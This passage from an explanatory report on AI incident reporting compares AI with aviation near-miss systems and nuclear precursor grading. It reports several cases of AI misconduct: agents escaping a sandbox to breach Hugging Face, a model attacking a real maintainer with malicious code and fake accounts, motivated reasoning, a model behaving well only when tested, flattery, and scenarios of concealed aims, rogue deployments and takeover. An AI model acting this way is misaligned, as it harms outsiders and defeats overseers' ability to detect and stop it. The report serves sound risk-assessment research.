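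Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes the requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. They also contain assessments rather than counts, so they may depend on argument as much as the estimates an analyst would want to check against them.

Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have separately agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how much they have used the agreement.

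### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash on the same approach after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

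The American government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff can confidentially report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA runs the system, so reports don't go directly to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes are excluded. The system has received more than two million reports.

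Even so, NASA warns users not to infer from the database how common a problem is. Reporting is voluntary, and some people are more likely to report than others. A pilot who may have broken a rule has an extra reason to report, because doing so offers protection from a penalty. Publicity can also increase reports, as it does for AI incidents. NASA does treat the number of reports as a lower limit on the number of events, much as Mengesha and colleagues treat AI incident counts.

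Airlines calculate rates from data that aircraft record on every flight. A computer can count the approaches that were too fast or too steep across thousands of landings, then divide by the number of flights. Pilots' reports help explain why those approaches happened. AI companies' logs could be used like the flight data if each company applied a fixed definition of an incident to all its agents' sessions and also reported the number of sessions. A voluntary reporting scheme for AI staff would be valuable for finding unfamiliar failures, but it would not show how often they occur.

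### Proposals for fuller reporting

In September, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Either change could have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. The paper also recommends independent investigations of serious enough cases, a more reliable way to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and rules specifying the data that developers must preserve. Its remaining proposals are a trial of legal protections for companies that report early and candidly, and a duty to fix failures and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

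The rules on preserving data would strongly affect later counts. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) explain in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need an agent's activity logs, details of the system and information about the tools it used. Public databases usually lack all of this. If companies kept it in a common format, analysts could recheck old sessions whenever someone proposed a better definition of a near miss. But GovAI's seven recommendations don't include having developers report how much their agents were used, so the records could still lack a denominator for calculating incident rates.

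Reviewing and writing up 20,000 episodes at an hour each would occupy about 11 people for a year, which a large AI company could easily afford. Government officials might have more work, because they would have to find the few important cases among thousands of trivial ones. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require companies to report every security problem.

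A narrower definition would reduce the number of reports but might exclude near misses that officials would want to see. Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step test, including a step for near misses, to decide which incidents need an international response. When they tried it on ten cases, the test excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had classed as a near miss.

Companies also worry about liability, since a candid report could become evidence in a lawsuit. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours, rules that protect companies from legal liability arising from what they report. Aviation's protection from penalties is a partial precedent, but it mainly protects individual pilots, whereas a similar rule for AI companies might protect the organisation whose decisions caused the incident. How far it did so would depend on whether the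 rule covered only the act of reporting or also the conduct being reported.

Without some protection, a duty to report near misses could discourage companies from looking for them. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its logs has nothing to report. Anthropic found its four incidents because it searched, and KQED noted in July that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others was not evidence that they had nothing to find. Requiring every company to run the same search each quarter would weaken the incentive not to look and make the results easier to compare.

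Confidentiality is harder to arrange for AI incident reports than for aviation reports. An agent's logs can contain customers' private data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should report from what it should keep for investigators. Removing names may not be enough. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so most readers could guess which one had lost control of 700 agents in July.

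## Grading severity and closeness to catastrophe

Even a complete set of company logs would mix trivial events with alarming ones, so an analyst would have to grade them. A scale can measure how much harm an event did or how close it came to something worse, and the two can give very different grades. In March 1975 an engineer at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and set fire to electrical cables. The fire disabled every emergency cooling system on one reactor, and operators had to cool it with pumps designed for other jobs. Nobody died, so a scale of harm would rank the fire below a fatal fall from a ladder. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that the fire had a 40% chance of leading to reactor core damage.

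An estimate of the probability of catastrophe depends on how close past incidents came to one. The American warning conferences gave nuclear analysts a rough measure of this, since each level was a step nearer to a launch. AI incident databases mostly grade incidents by harm instead.

### Two ways to grade a reactor fault

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) combines harm and closeness to catastrophe in one number. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed it in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. The scale has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below, according to the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that levels 1 to 3 are called incidents and levels 4 to 7 accidents.

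Officials rate an event by its effect on people and the environment, on the barriers that keep radiation inside the plant, and on defence in depth, the series of safety measures that must all fail before a serious accident can happen. The last criterion allows them to rate an event that harmed nobody. In an early manual, the IAEA (2001) tells them to identify the worst consequences the event could have had, then judge how effective the safety provisions were.

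An event that only weakened defence in depth can reach level 3 at most. The encyclopedia article *International Nuclear Event Scale* describes that level as a near-accident at a power plant "with no safety provisions remaining". Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, gives the example of a 1989 event at the Vandellós plant in Spain. It places a 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan one level higher because two workers received fatal doses of radiation.

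Level 5 also covers very different events. It includes the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which severely damaged a reactor core. The IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (INES) also lists the 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in which an abandoned radioactive source killed four people. INES works as a summary for the public, but its levels can't be used to estimate a probability.

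The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme measures only closeness to catastrophe, which it expresses as a probability. The agency set up the programme after Three Mile Island, according to its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024). Plant operators must report certain failures to the NRC. A contractor fully reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year and discards about 85%. NRC analysts take the remaining 15 to 30 or so and calculate how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

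Analysts start with a computer model of the sequences of failures that would damage the individual nuclear plant's core. They map the failures that occurred onto those sequences (NRC, 1999), then calculate the chance that everything else needed for core damage would have failed too.

In an invented example, a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the grid. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start 3% of the time. If neither starts, operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. The chance of core damage is therefore 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about one in 11,000. If one generator was already under repair when the storm hit, the chance is 0.03 × 0.1, or three in 1,000. Even if the storm did no damage in either case, core damage was over 30 times more likely in the second.

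The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently, but the NRC's models also allow for faults that could disable both. If inspectors find broken equipment before anyone has needed it, the analysts calculate how much its failure raised the probability of core damage while it was out of action.

An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, an important precursor if it is at least one in 10,000, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, for example, cracks and corrosion were found in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Debris could also have clogged part of the emergency cooling system, and some of its pumps might have failed. No accident had begun, but the NRC graded these conditions at six in 1,000. As of July 2024, it had found no significant precursors since.

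The NRC's list allows a rough check on the grades. The probabilities for the 49 significant precursors from 1973 onwards add up to about 1.0. If the grades are right, events like these should have caused about one core-damage accident, and American power reactors had one in that period, at Three Mile Island. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because a single accident is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an expected number from 0.03 to 5.6. The total also depends mostly on two events, Browns Ferry and a 1978 failure at Rancho Seco in California, which account for 0.7 of it.

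The grades also involve judgement. When Hurricane David cut the power to the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1979, the reactor was already shut down. The analysts assumed a 75% chance that the same thing could have happened while the reactor was running. Most plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, so analysts have to assess those risks separately.

The programme also excludes security reports, so it is little help in grading deliberate attacks, in which someone looks for the weakest safeguard. Many AI incidents are deliberate, and an AI agent may also look for a way around a safeguard.

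### What the AI scales measure

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote an early severity scale for the AI Incident Database that graded actual harm and near misses together. According to the database's definitions, harm was "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", and "critical" if many people were killed or almost killed. A robot that killed three workers would therefore get the same grade as one that almost killed three.

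CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, a later and more detailed framework, separates tangible harm, which people can observe and verify, from intangible harm, which they cannot observe directly. CSET notes that data on tangible harm are more consistent and easier to analyse. Crashes and lost savings are therefore easier to grade than manipulation.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A language model assigns the grades. Ten of the categories come from CSET, and MIT added psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and epistemic harm, which concerns what people know and believe.

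The tracker grades how much harm of each type an incident caused. The lowest grade includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so most near misses will get the same grade as trivial events. If an engineer stops an agent seconds before it shuts down a power grid, the incident gets the same grade for infrastructure damage as one in which a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe.

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, has published level definitions for the ten original categories. It wrote them for a survey in which experts estimated how likely 24 AI risks were to cause each level of harm between 2025 and 2030. The levels cover wide ranges of harm, as two of the categories show.

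| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or an existential threat to humanity | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |

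The survey's threshold for "catastrophic" is much higher than that of California's law, which uses the word for a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An accident that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but reach only level 3 in the survey. Level 5 requires about a million deaths.

The top level is also very broad. It would include both an event that killed 1.1 million people and one that killed all eight billion, more than 7,000 times as many. The phrase "existential threat" is ambiguous because a threat is something that might happen, so a rater could put a near miss for human extinction at level 5 even if nobody had been hurt. A financial loss of $50 billion does not fit any level.

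Loss of human control has no category of its own. If it were permanent, it would presumably reach level 5 for the loss of rights or democracy. Its early stages, such as an agent disabling its monitor, might cause no harm in any category.

The OECD comes closer to grading potential harm with its category of hazards, and it also proposes terms for serious hazards, serious incidents and disasters. But these terms distinguish events by how bad the harm is or could be. An event with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster and one with a one-in-a-million chance could both be serious hazards, if a rater thought a disaster was plausible in each case.

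### How reliable the grades are

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of MIT's classifier. A language model first summarised each incident and identified the harms. In a second request, it graded the harms from that summary alone, because commentary in the news reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that the model's grade differed from a person's by one or two levels for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Disagreements were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers.

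The classifier has improved since then. The MIT AI Incident Tracker now reports that the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the figures has not yet appeared. Two experts may disagree often, so it is hard to judge how reliable the classifier is without those figures. TIME noted that the approach had "yet to be fully validated".

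Classification errors matter most at the top of the scale, where incidents are rare. The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers about 1,600 incidents, according to its *How is AI harming us?*. Suppose ten of them truly belong at level 4, and the classifier gets all ten right but wrongly raises 1% of the others to that level. It would then place about 26 incidents at level 4, about 16 of them wrongly. Individual errors can also be large. Most levels of financial loss span a factor of 100, so an error of two levels misstates the loss by a factor of about 10,000.

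People can also interpret the same scale differently. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses MIT's scale in an eight-step test, which it applies to ten incidents. It gives an estimated level 5 to the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify 37,000 targets, but even 37,000 deaths would be level 4 under the survey's definition of physical harm. The paper's own summary of level 5 is looser, "widespread, potentially irreversible harm", which may explain the difference.

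Gomez and colleagues also found that the scale worked badly for manipulation and psychological harm. They tested it on the mass production of sexualised fake images with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which reached about 6,700 images an hour, and on psychological harm among chatbot users, which included reports of people going to hospital or dying. Each case scored level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. It also didn't account for the fact that some of the images showed children. They called the severity step "essentially non-functional" for this kind of harm. Their test picked out both cases only because the harm had spread across borders.

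MIT's newer categories for psychological harm and child abuse partly address this criticism. But the tracker still grades incidents one at a time, and MIT warns that it does not capture harm that builds up across many events.

Loss of control is hard to grade because, according to Gomez and colleagues, it is among the areas where people have not yet worked out what the harms are or how they come about.

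### Three incidents, graded twice

Three incidents of different kinds show how far the two grades can diverge. The first is the series of fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. The second is the exposure of a database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. The database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which let software act for an account. Security researchers got into it in less than three minutes in January 2026 and reported the problem, which was contained within hours. The third is July's breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

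The harm levels below follow the survey's definitions, except Moltbook's levels, which come from Gomez and colleagues. Catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or a permanent loss of human control.

| Incident | Harm | What limited the harm | Closeness to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot crashes | Level 3, for more than a dozen fatal accidents | Each crash involved only the people at the scene | No obvious path |
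| Moltbook database | Level 2–3 | Researchers found the problem and reported it | Unknown |
| Hugging Face breach | Level 1 for injuries, probably 2 or 3 for financial loss | Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack | Unknown, but with a conceivable path |

The crashes did the most physical harm, yet it is hard to see how one of them could have grown into a catastrophe. A faulty update might cause thousands of cars to crash at once, but that would be a different event. Although the Hugging Face breach injured nobody, most people worried about losing control of AI would rank it first, because agents got out of a sandbox and acted against outsiders.

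Moltbook shows why potential harm and closeness need separate grades. Gomez and colleagues rated its potential harm at level 4–5 because some of the exposed agent accounts had permission to handle money. That grade describes how bad the result could have been if criminals had exploited the database. The chance of that result depends on how likely criminals were to find the database first and what the accounts would have let them do.

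Gomez and colleagues propose a test for near misses as the last of their eight steps. The test triggers an international alert if somebody narrowly averted an event that would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries.

The near-miss step works well for the first two incidents. It discards the Autopilot crashes because the harm happened and stayed at level 3. It gives Moltbook an alert, as it did in Gomez and colleagues' test.

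The Hugging Face breach is harder to grade. One assessor might answer yes because of what 700 agents could have done with access to five companies, while another might answer no because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Even if both answered yes, their answers would not indicate whether the chance of severe harm was one in three or one in 3,000. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that their test also does not distinguish between harm that a working safeguard prevented and harm that people escaped by luck. Historians of nuclear close calls disagree about the same distinction.

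They also propose grading how much of an incident's damage is permanent. An assessor asks in turn whether people can stop the harm, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the effects on society. Each stage gets a score from 0 (complete recovery) to 1 (no recovery). If nobody can regain control, that stage and all later ones get a 1. This scale suits loss of control better than a count of injuries does, but it still measures the outcome. The Hugging Face breach would score close to 0 for the first two stages, because people stopped it and OpenAI kept control of its models.

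Gomez and colleagues recommend basing the first assessment of an incident on the worst case that the early evidence allows. That is sensible in an emergency, when waiting could cause harm. But this assessment doesn't measure how likely the worst case is, and an analyst who treated it as a probability would greatly exaggerate the risk.

### Counting the barriers that were left

To grade the Hugging Face breach the way the NRC grades a reactor fault, an analyst would need to list the barriers that remained and estimate the chance that each would fail. The sandbox and the staff on call had already failed to stop the agents. A permanent loss of human control would probably have required at least three more steps. The agents would have had to get a copy of a model running on computers that OpenAI did not control and keep it running after people noticed. The copy would then have had to gain enough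 power that nobody could reverse the situation.

If each of these barriers had a 1% chance of failing, the probability of catastrophe would have been one in a million, just enough for the breach to count as a precursor under the NRC's threshold. With a 10% chance each, it would have been one in 1,000. With a 50% chance each, it would have been one in eight, higher than the grade of any reactor event since 1973 except Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco. The highest result is 125,000 times the lowest, and no incident record shows which is closer to the true probability.

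The multiplication could also be too optimistic because it treats the barriers as independent. A model skilled enough to get past one may be more likely to get past the next. Reactors have shared faults too, but the NRC can study those in plants that have run for decades. Plant operators regularly test pumps, valves and generators, so analysts know roughly how often each type fails. Failure rates for AI monitors are harder to estimate because a new model may defeat a monitor that stopped the previous one. Unlike a pump, a model might also deliberately pass its tests and then misbehave when it matters.

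AI companies could still collect some of the missing figures. They already measure how often a model tries to leave its sandbox when a task requires doing so. They could also stage attacks to measure how often a monitor detects them and how quickly staff respond. These figures might be enough to build a rough model of the barriers for one company's agents over a few months.

Such a model would need a clearly defined end point, and the NRC's is a useful example. The NRC calculates the probability of core damage, a physical condition that engineers can recognise, and leaves out what might follow. The Three Mile Island accident damaged the core without causing mass deaths. An equivalent for AI could be a model running where its developer cannot shut it down, which Gomez and colleagues already treat as grounds for immediate international escalation. A company could estimate the chance of reaching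 that point partly from tests. An analyst would have no failure rates for the steps from there to a catastrophe and would have to rely on argument.

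## Whether small failures and catastrophes have the same causes

Engineers can use pump failures to estimate the probability of reactor core damage because they know how one can lead to the other. Nobody has shown a similar connection for most AI incidents, so an analyst who uses them to estimate the probability of catastrophe has to assume one. Safety researchers call this assumption the common cause hypothesis. It holds that minor and major accidents in a system have the same causes, which would make frequent small failures evidence about rare large ones. If it is false for AI, the number of incidents could fall for years while the risk of catastrophe rose.

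### Heinrich's triangle

The hypothesis that small failures and catastrophes have the same causes comes from factory safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company studied insurance claims and employers' records and estimated that of every 330 accidents of the same kind, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew these figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top. A factory that accepted the hypothesis could look for the causes of major injuries in its harmless accidents, before anyone was badly hurt.

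The triangle claims that minor and serious accidents have the same causes and that they occur in a fixed ratio, but either claim can be true without the other. Oil on a workshop floor may cause many harmless slips and an occasional broken wrist. On a walkway 20 metres up, the same oil would kill a much larger share of the people who slipped, so the ratio would be very different even though the cause was the same. A factory might also record 29 strained backs for every boiler explosion, yet preventing the strains would not prevent the explosions.

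Heinrich's ratio has little support. His original records are lost, so nobody can check the figures, and he counted any injury that an employer reported to an insurer or the state as "major". In 1969 Frank Bird, who worked for another insurer, analysed about 1.75 million accidents and found ten minor injuries for every serious one, where Heinrich had found 29.

Estimating the probability of AI catastrophe from incident records requires a stable ratio of catastrophes to near misses, because that ratio is the escalation probability. It doesn't have to match Heinrich's numbers. Even if small AI failures and catastrophes had the same causes, an analyst would still have to find the ratio.

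### A railway study and a refinery explosion

Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf (2004) argued in *Accident versus near miss causation* that many earlier studies had tested the ratio and then drawn conclusions about causes. They compared causes directly, using reports from UK railways. They divided the events into near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed someone, and sorted the causes into 21 types. If the hypothesis is right, each type should account for about the same share of causes at all three levels.

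Only three of the 21 types of cause differed significantly, which Wright and van der Schaaf called qualified support for shared causes. With 21 independent comparisons at a 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant difference on average, and three or more about 8% of the time. The study is good evidence that most railway near misses have much the same causes as ordinary railway accidents. It is weaker evidence about disasters, because its most severe category combined deaths with injuries, and collisions that kill dozens are rare even among fatal accidents.

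The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is the standard counterexample to the idea that small failures and catastrophes have the same causes. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the site's low rate of personal injuries had led managers to think the plant was safer than it was. Cuts and falls have different causes from an overfilled tower, so gloves and handrails can reduce injuries without making an explosion less likely.

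The refinery also had more relevant warnings. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents, and most start-ups of the unit had involved high liquid levels in the tower. BP had not investigated these events, though their number was good reason to worry. The common cause hypothesis was therefore plausible for the refinery's vapour releases but false for its minor injuries, and a single total of both would have hidden this difference.

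### The argument for AI

The case for applying the hypothesis to AI has three premises:

1. Some incidents arise from a general tendency in AI systems, such as pursuing a high score at the expense of what the user wanted.
2. The tendency persists as systems become more capable.
3. With greater capability and access, the same tendency causes much greater harm.

If all three are true, an agent cheating on a test today and an agent seizing control in the future would have the same cause but different consequences, like the slip on the workshop floor and the slip on the high walkway.

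Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, made an argument of this kind at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and saw meaningful risk even within six to 12 months. The concern is that training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and that more complex systems are learning to game the grading.

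Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures* gives one reason why a system that seeks a high score might take over. While people can check its work, such a system can score well by pleasing them. Once it is powerful enough, it could secure its score more reliably by taking control of whatever assigns the score and then preventing anyone from taking that control back. Nobody has observed that last step, so this part of the case rests on argument rather than recorded events.

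### Evidence of a general tendency

The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI was testing how well models could hack, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

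In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this was an isolated case. They tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each challenge had an authorised target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it, which gave the model a reason to try something else. They counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

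| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack on an outsider | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
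| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

Six models from two companies each made at least one attempt, so the behaviour is not limited to one model or one badly designed test. But the percentages come from tests that encouraged misbehaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

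Järviniemi and colleagues also looked for the cause by returning to the original incident and editing the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. All the actions that followed were simulated. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run, although when the researchers asked it separately, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

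The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reasoning that Mythos 5 used about whether the maintainer was real. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a planted character, although many real programmers use them. Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. If the model had simply been confused, some of its errors should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

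Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. This is close to Christiano's account. However, the researchers had no access to details of the training and describe their evidence about it as relatively indirect. All their scenarios were hacking challenges, so they can't tell whether the same model would harm outsiders to complete other work, such as preparing a set of accounts.

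There is some evidence of a similar problem in a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company traced this partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Rewarding the appearance of success might produce behaviors as different as a chatbot's flattery and an agent's attack on a stranger. If so, the first premise would also cover some incidents that don't involve agents.

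### Whether the tendency persists

The rate of attempted attacks rose with each OpenAI release, from 0% to 7% to 32%. Among Anthropic's models, it rose from 8% for Opus 4.8 to 60% for Mythos 5, then fell to 1% or less in later models. The rise between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its text in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked more often if it could have continued.

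The models' stated reasons help explain the rise. GPT-5.5 never attempted an attack, but its stated reasons were mostly practical barriers, as were those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. A model that holds back because it can't create an account may go further once it can, even if its aims haven't changed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% and would look identical in an incident database, but GPT-5.5's result is much less reassuring.

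Anthropic's later results are the best evidence that the tendency does not persist. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If the runs were independent, this rules out a rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. If training caused the fall from 60%, developers can greatly weaken the tendency within months of seeing it.

The later models were also much better at recognising that they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test might not behave well elsewhere, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from a real improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

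The 32% result for GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, may overstate the risk in a real network. In 89% of runs, the model's reasoning correctly stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt. But in July, Mythos 5 had also decided that its target was simulated, when the target was a real person.

The second premise is therefore true of some successive models and possibly false of others. An analyst can't assume that a tendency measured this year will be as strong next year, or that it has disappeared if the measured rate falls to zero.

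### Whether greater capability means greater harm

Researchers at METR, which measures AI time horizons, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards or training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

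The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but removed nothing. The review is still the judgement of informed outsiders, and it supports the third premise. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models become more capable.

But the same finding makes incident counts less useful for estimating how often catastrophes will occur. If no model in July could have carried out a takeover, every incident up to then had almost no chance of escalating into one, however alarming the model's behaviour. Multiplying even 10,000 such incidents by that probability gives a low estimate of the risk from July's models, and the result can't be used to estimate the risk from later models.

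That protection may already be weakening in some places. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents working inside companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI may already have been able, and inclined, to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing. A small rogue deployment is still far from one that governments can't shut down. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in mid-July, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

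Greater capability can also reduce harm. A more capable model may better understand what its user wants, and newer chatbots seem to have handled conversations about self-harm better than older ones. The third premise therefore depends on the second, because greater capability makes a harmful tendency more dangerous only if the tendency is still there.

### Sorting incidents by pathway

Even if all three premises are true, they cover only some of the incidents in public databases. A catastrophe could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take control from people, or mass-casualty misuse, in which somebody uses AI to kill a very large number of people. These would happen in different ways, and many common incidents have no clear connection with either.

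| Type of incident | Shared pathway | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets round a control or attacks an outsider to finish a task | Takeover | It gains access that nobody gave it |
| A model deceives its developer, fakes logs or behaves well only when tested | Takeover | People lose the means to notice and stop it |
| A chatbot helps someone plan a poisoning | Mass-casualty misuse | A more capable model might help with a deadlier weapon |
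| Criminals use an agent to break into computer systems | Mass-casualty misuse, in some cases | The same skills could disable a hospital or power grid |
| Voice-cloning fraud and fake advertisements | Neither | More fraud means more victims but not mass deaths |
| A self-driving car crashes, or an earthquake alert fails | Neither | The fault is confined to one task |
| An algorithm wrongly accuses families or misidentifies a suspect | Neither | The harm comes from officials relying on a wrong result |
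| A chatbot reinforces a user's delusions | Unclear | It may share a cause with agents that cheat, but has no obvious route to mass harm |

"Neither" describes the route to catastrophe, not the importance of the incident. Some harms in those rows have ruined or ended people's lives.

An incident that shares only a capability with a possible catastrophe is weaker evidence of how likely the catastrophe is than an incident that shares its cause. Political influence operations made up 25 of the AI Incident Database's 148 new entries from May through July, and they show that AI can help mislead the public. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that an AI system resisting a shutdown could also mislead the public, leaving people unsure whether the danger came from the AI, its makers or the government. The existing operations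 happened because people wanted to influence politics, so although counting them may help show what such a system could do, it doesn't indicate how likely one is to try.

Sorting also requires knowing why an incident happened, and a database entry may not make that clear. The agent that tried to delete Summer Yue's emails carried on after she told it to stop, which seems to put the incident in the first row. But by Yue's account, the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed a long session to save space. Better memory might fix that fault, but it would not fix an agent that remembered the instruction and ignored it.

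At most 11 of those 148 entries are likely to fall in the takeover rows. These are the entries on agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If all 11 did, and their number doubled over the next three months while the number of other entries fell by 10%, the total would drop from 148 to about 145. Someone watching only the total would conclude that things had improved slightly, much as BP's managers did when they relied on injury rates.

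### A system that hides its aims

The common cause argument assumes that a dangerous system would also fail in small ways, which may not be true of a system that understood its situation and had aims its developer would reject. Each small act of disobedience would risk exposing those aims, and the developer could then retrain the system or shut it down. The system would therefore have a reason to behave perfectly until it was likely to succeed. If it did, incident records would contain no earlier failures by the most dangerous system.

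Current models already have part of the ability they would need to hide their behaviour from evaluators. Gibbs reports Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested" and already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. AISI's results are compatible with this, since Anthropic's newest models made the fewest attacks and were much more aware of being tested. No one has shown that those models are hiding anything, but a model that was hiding something could produce the same results.

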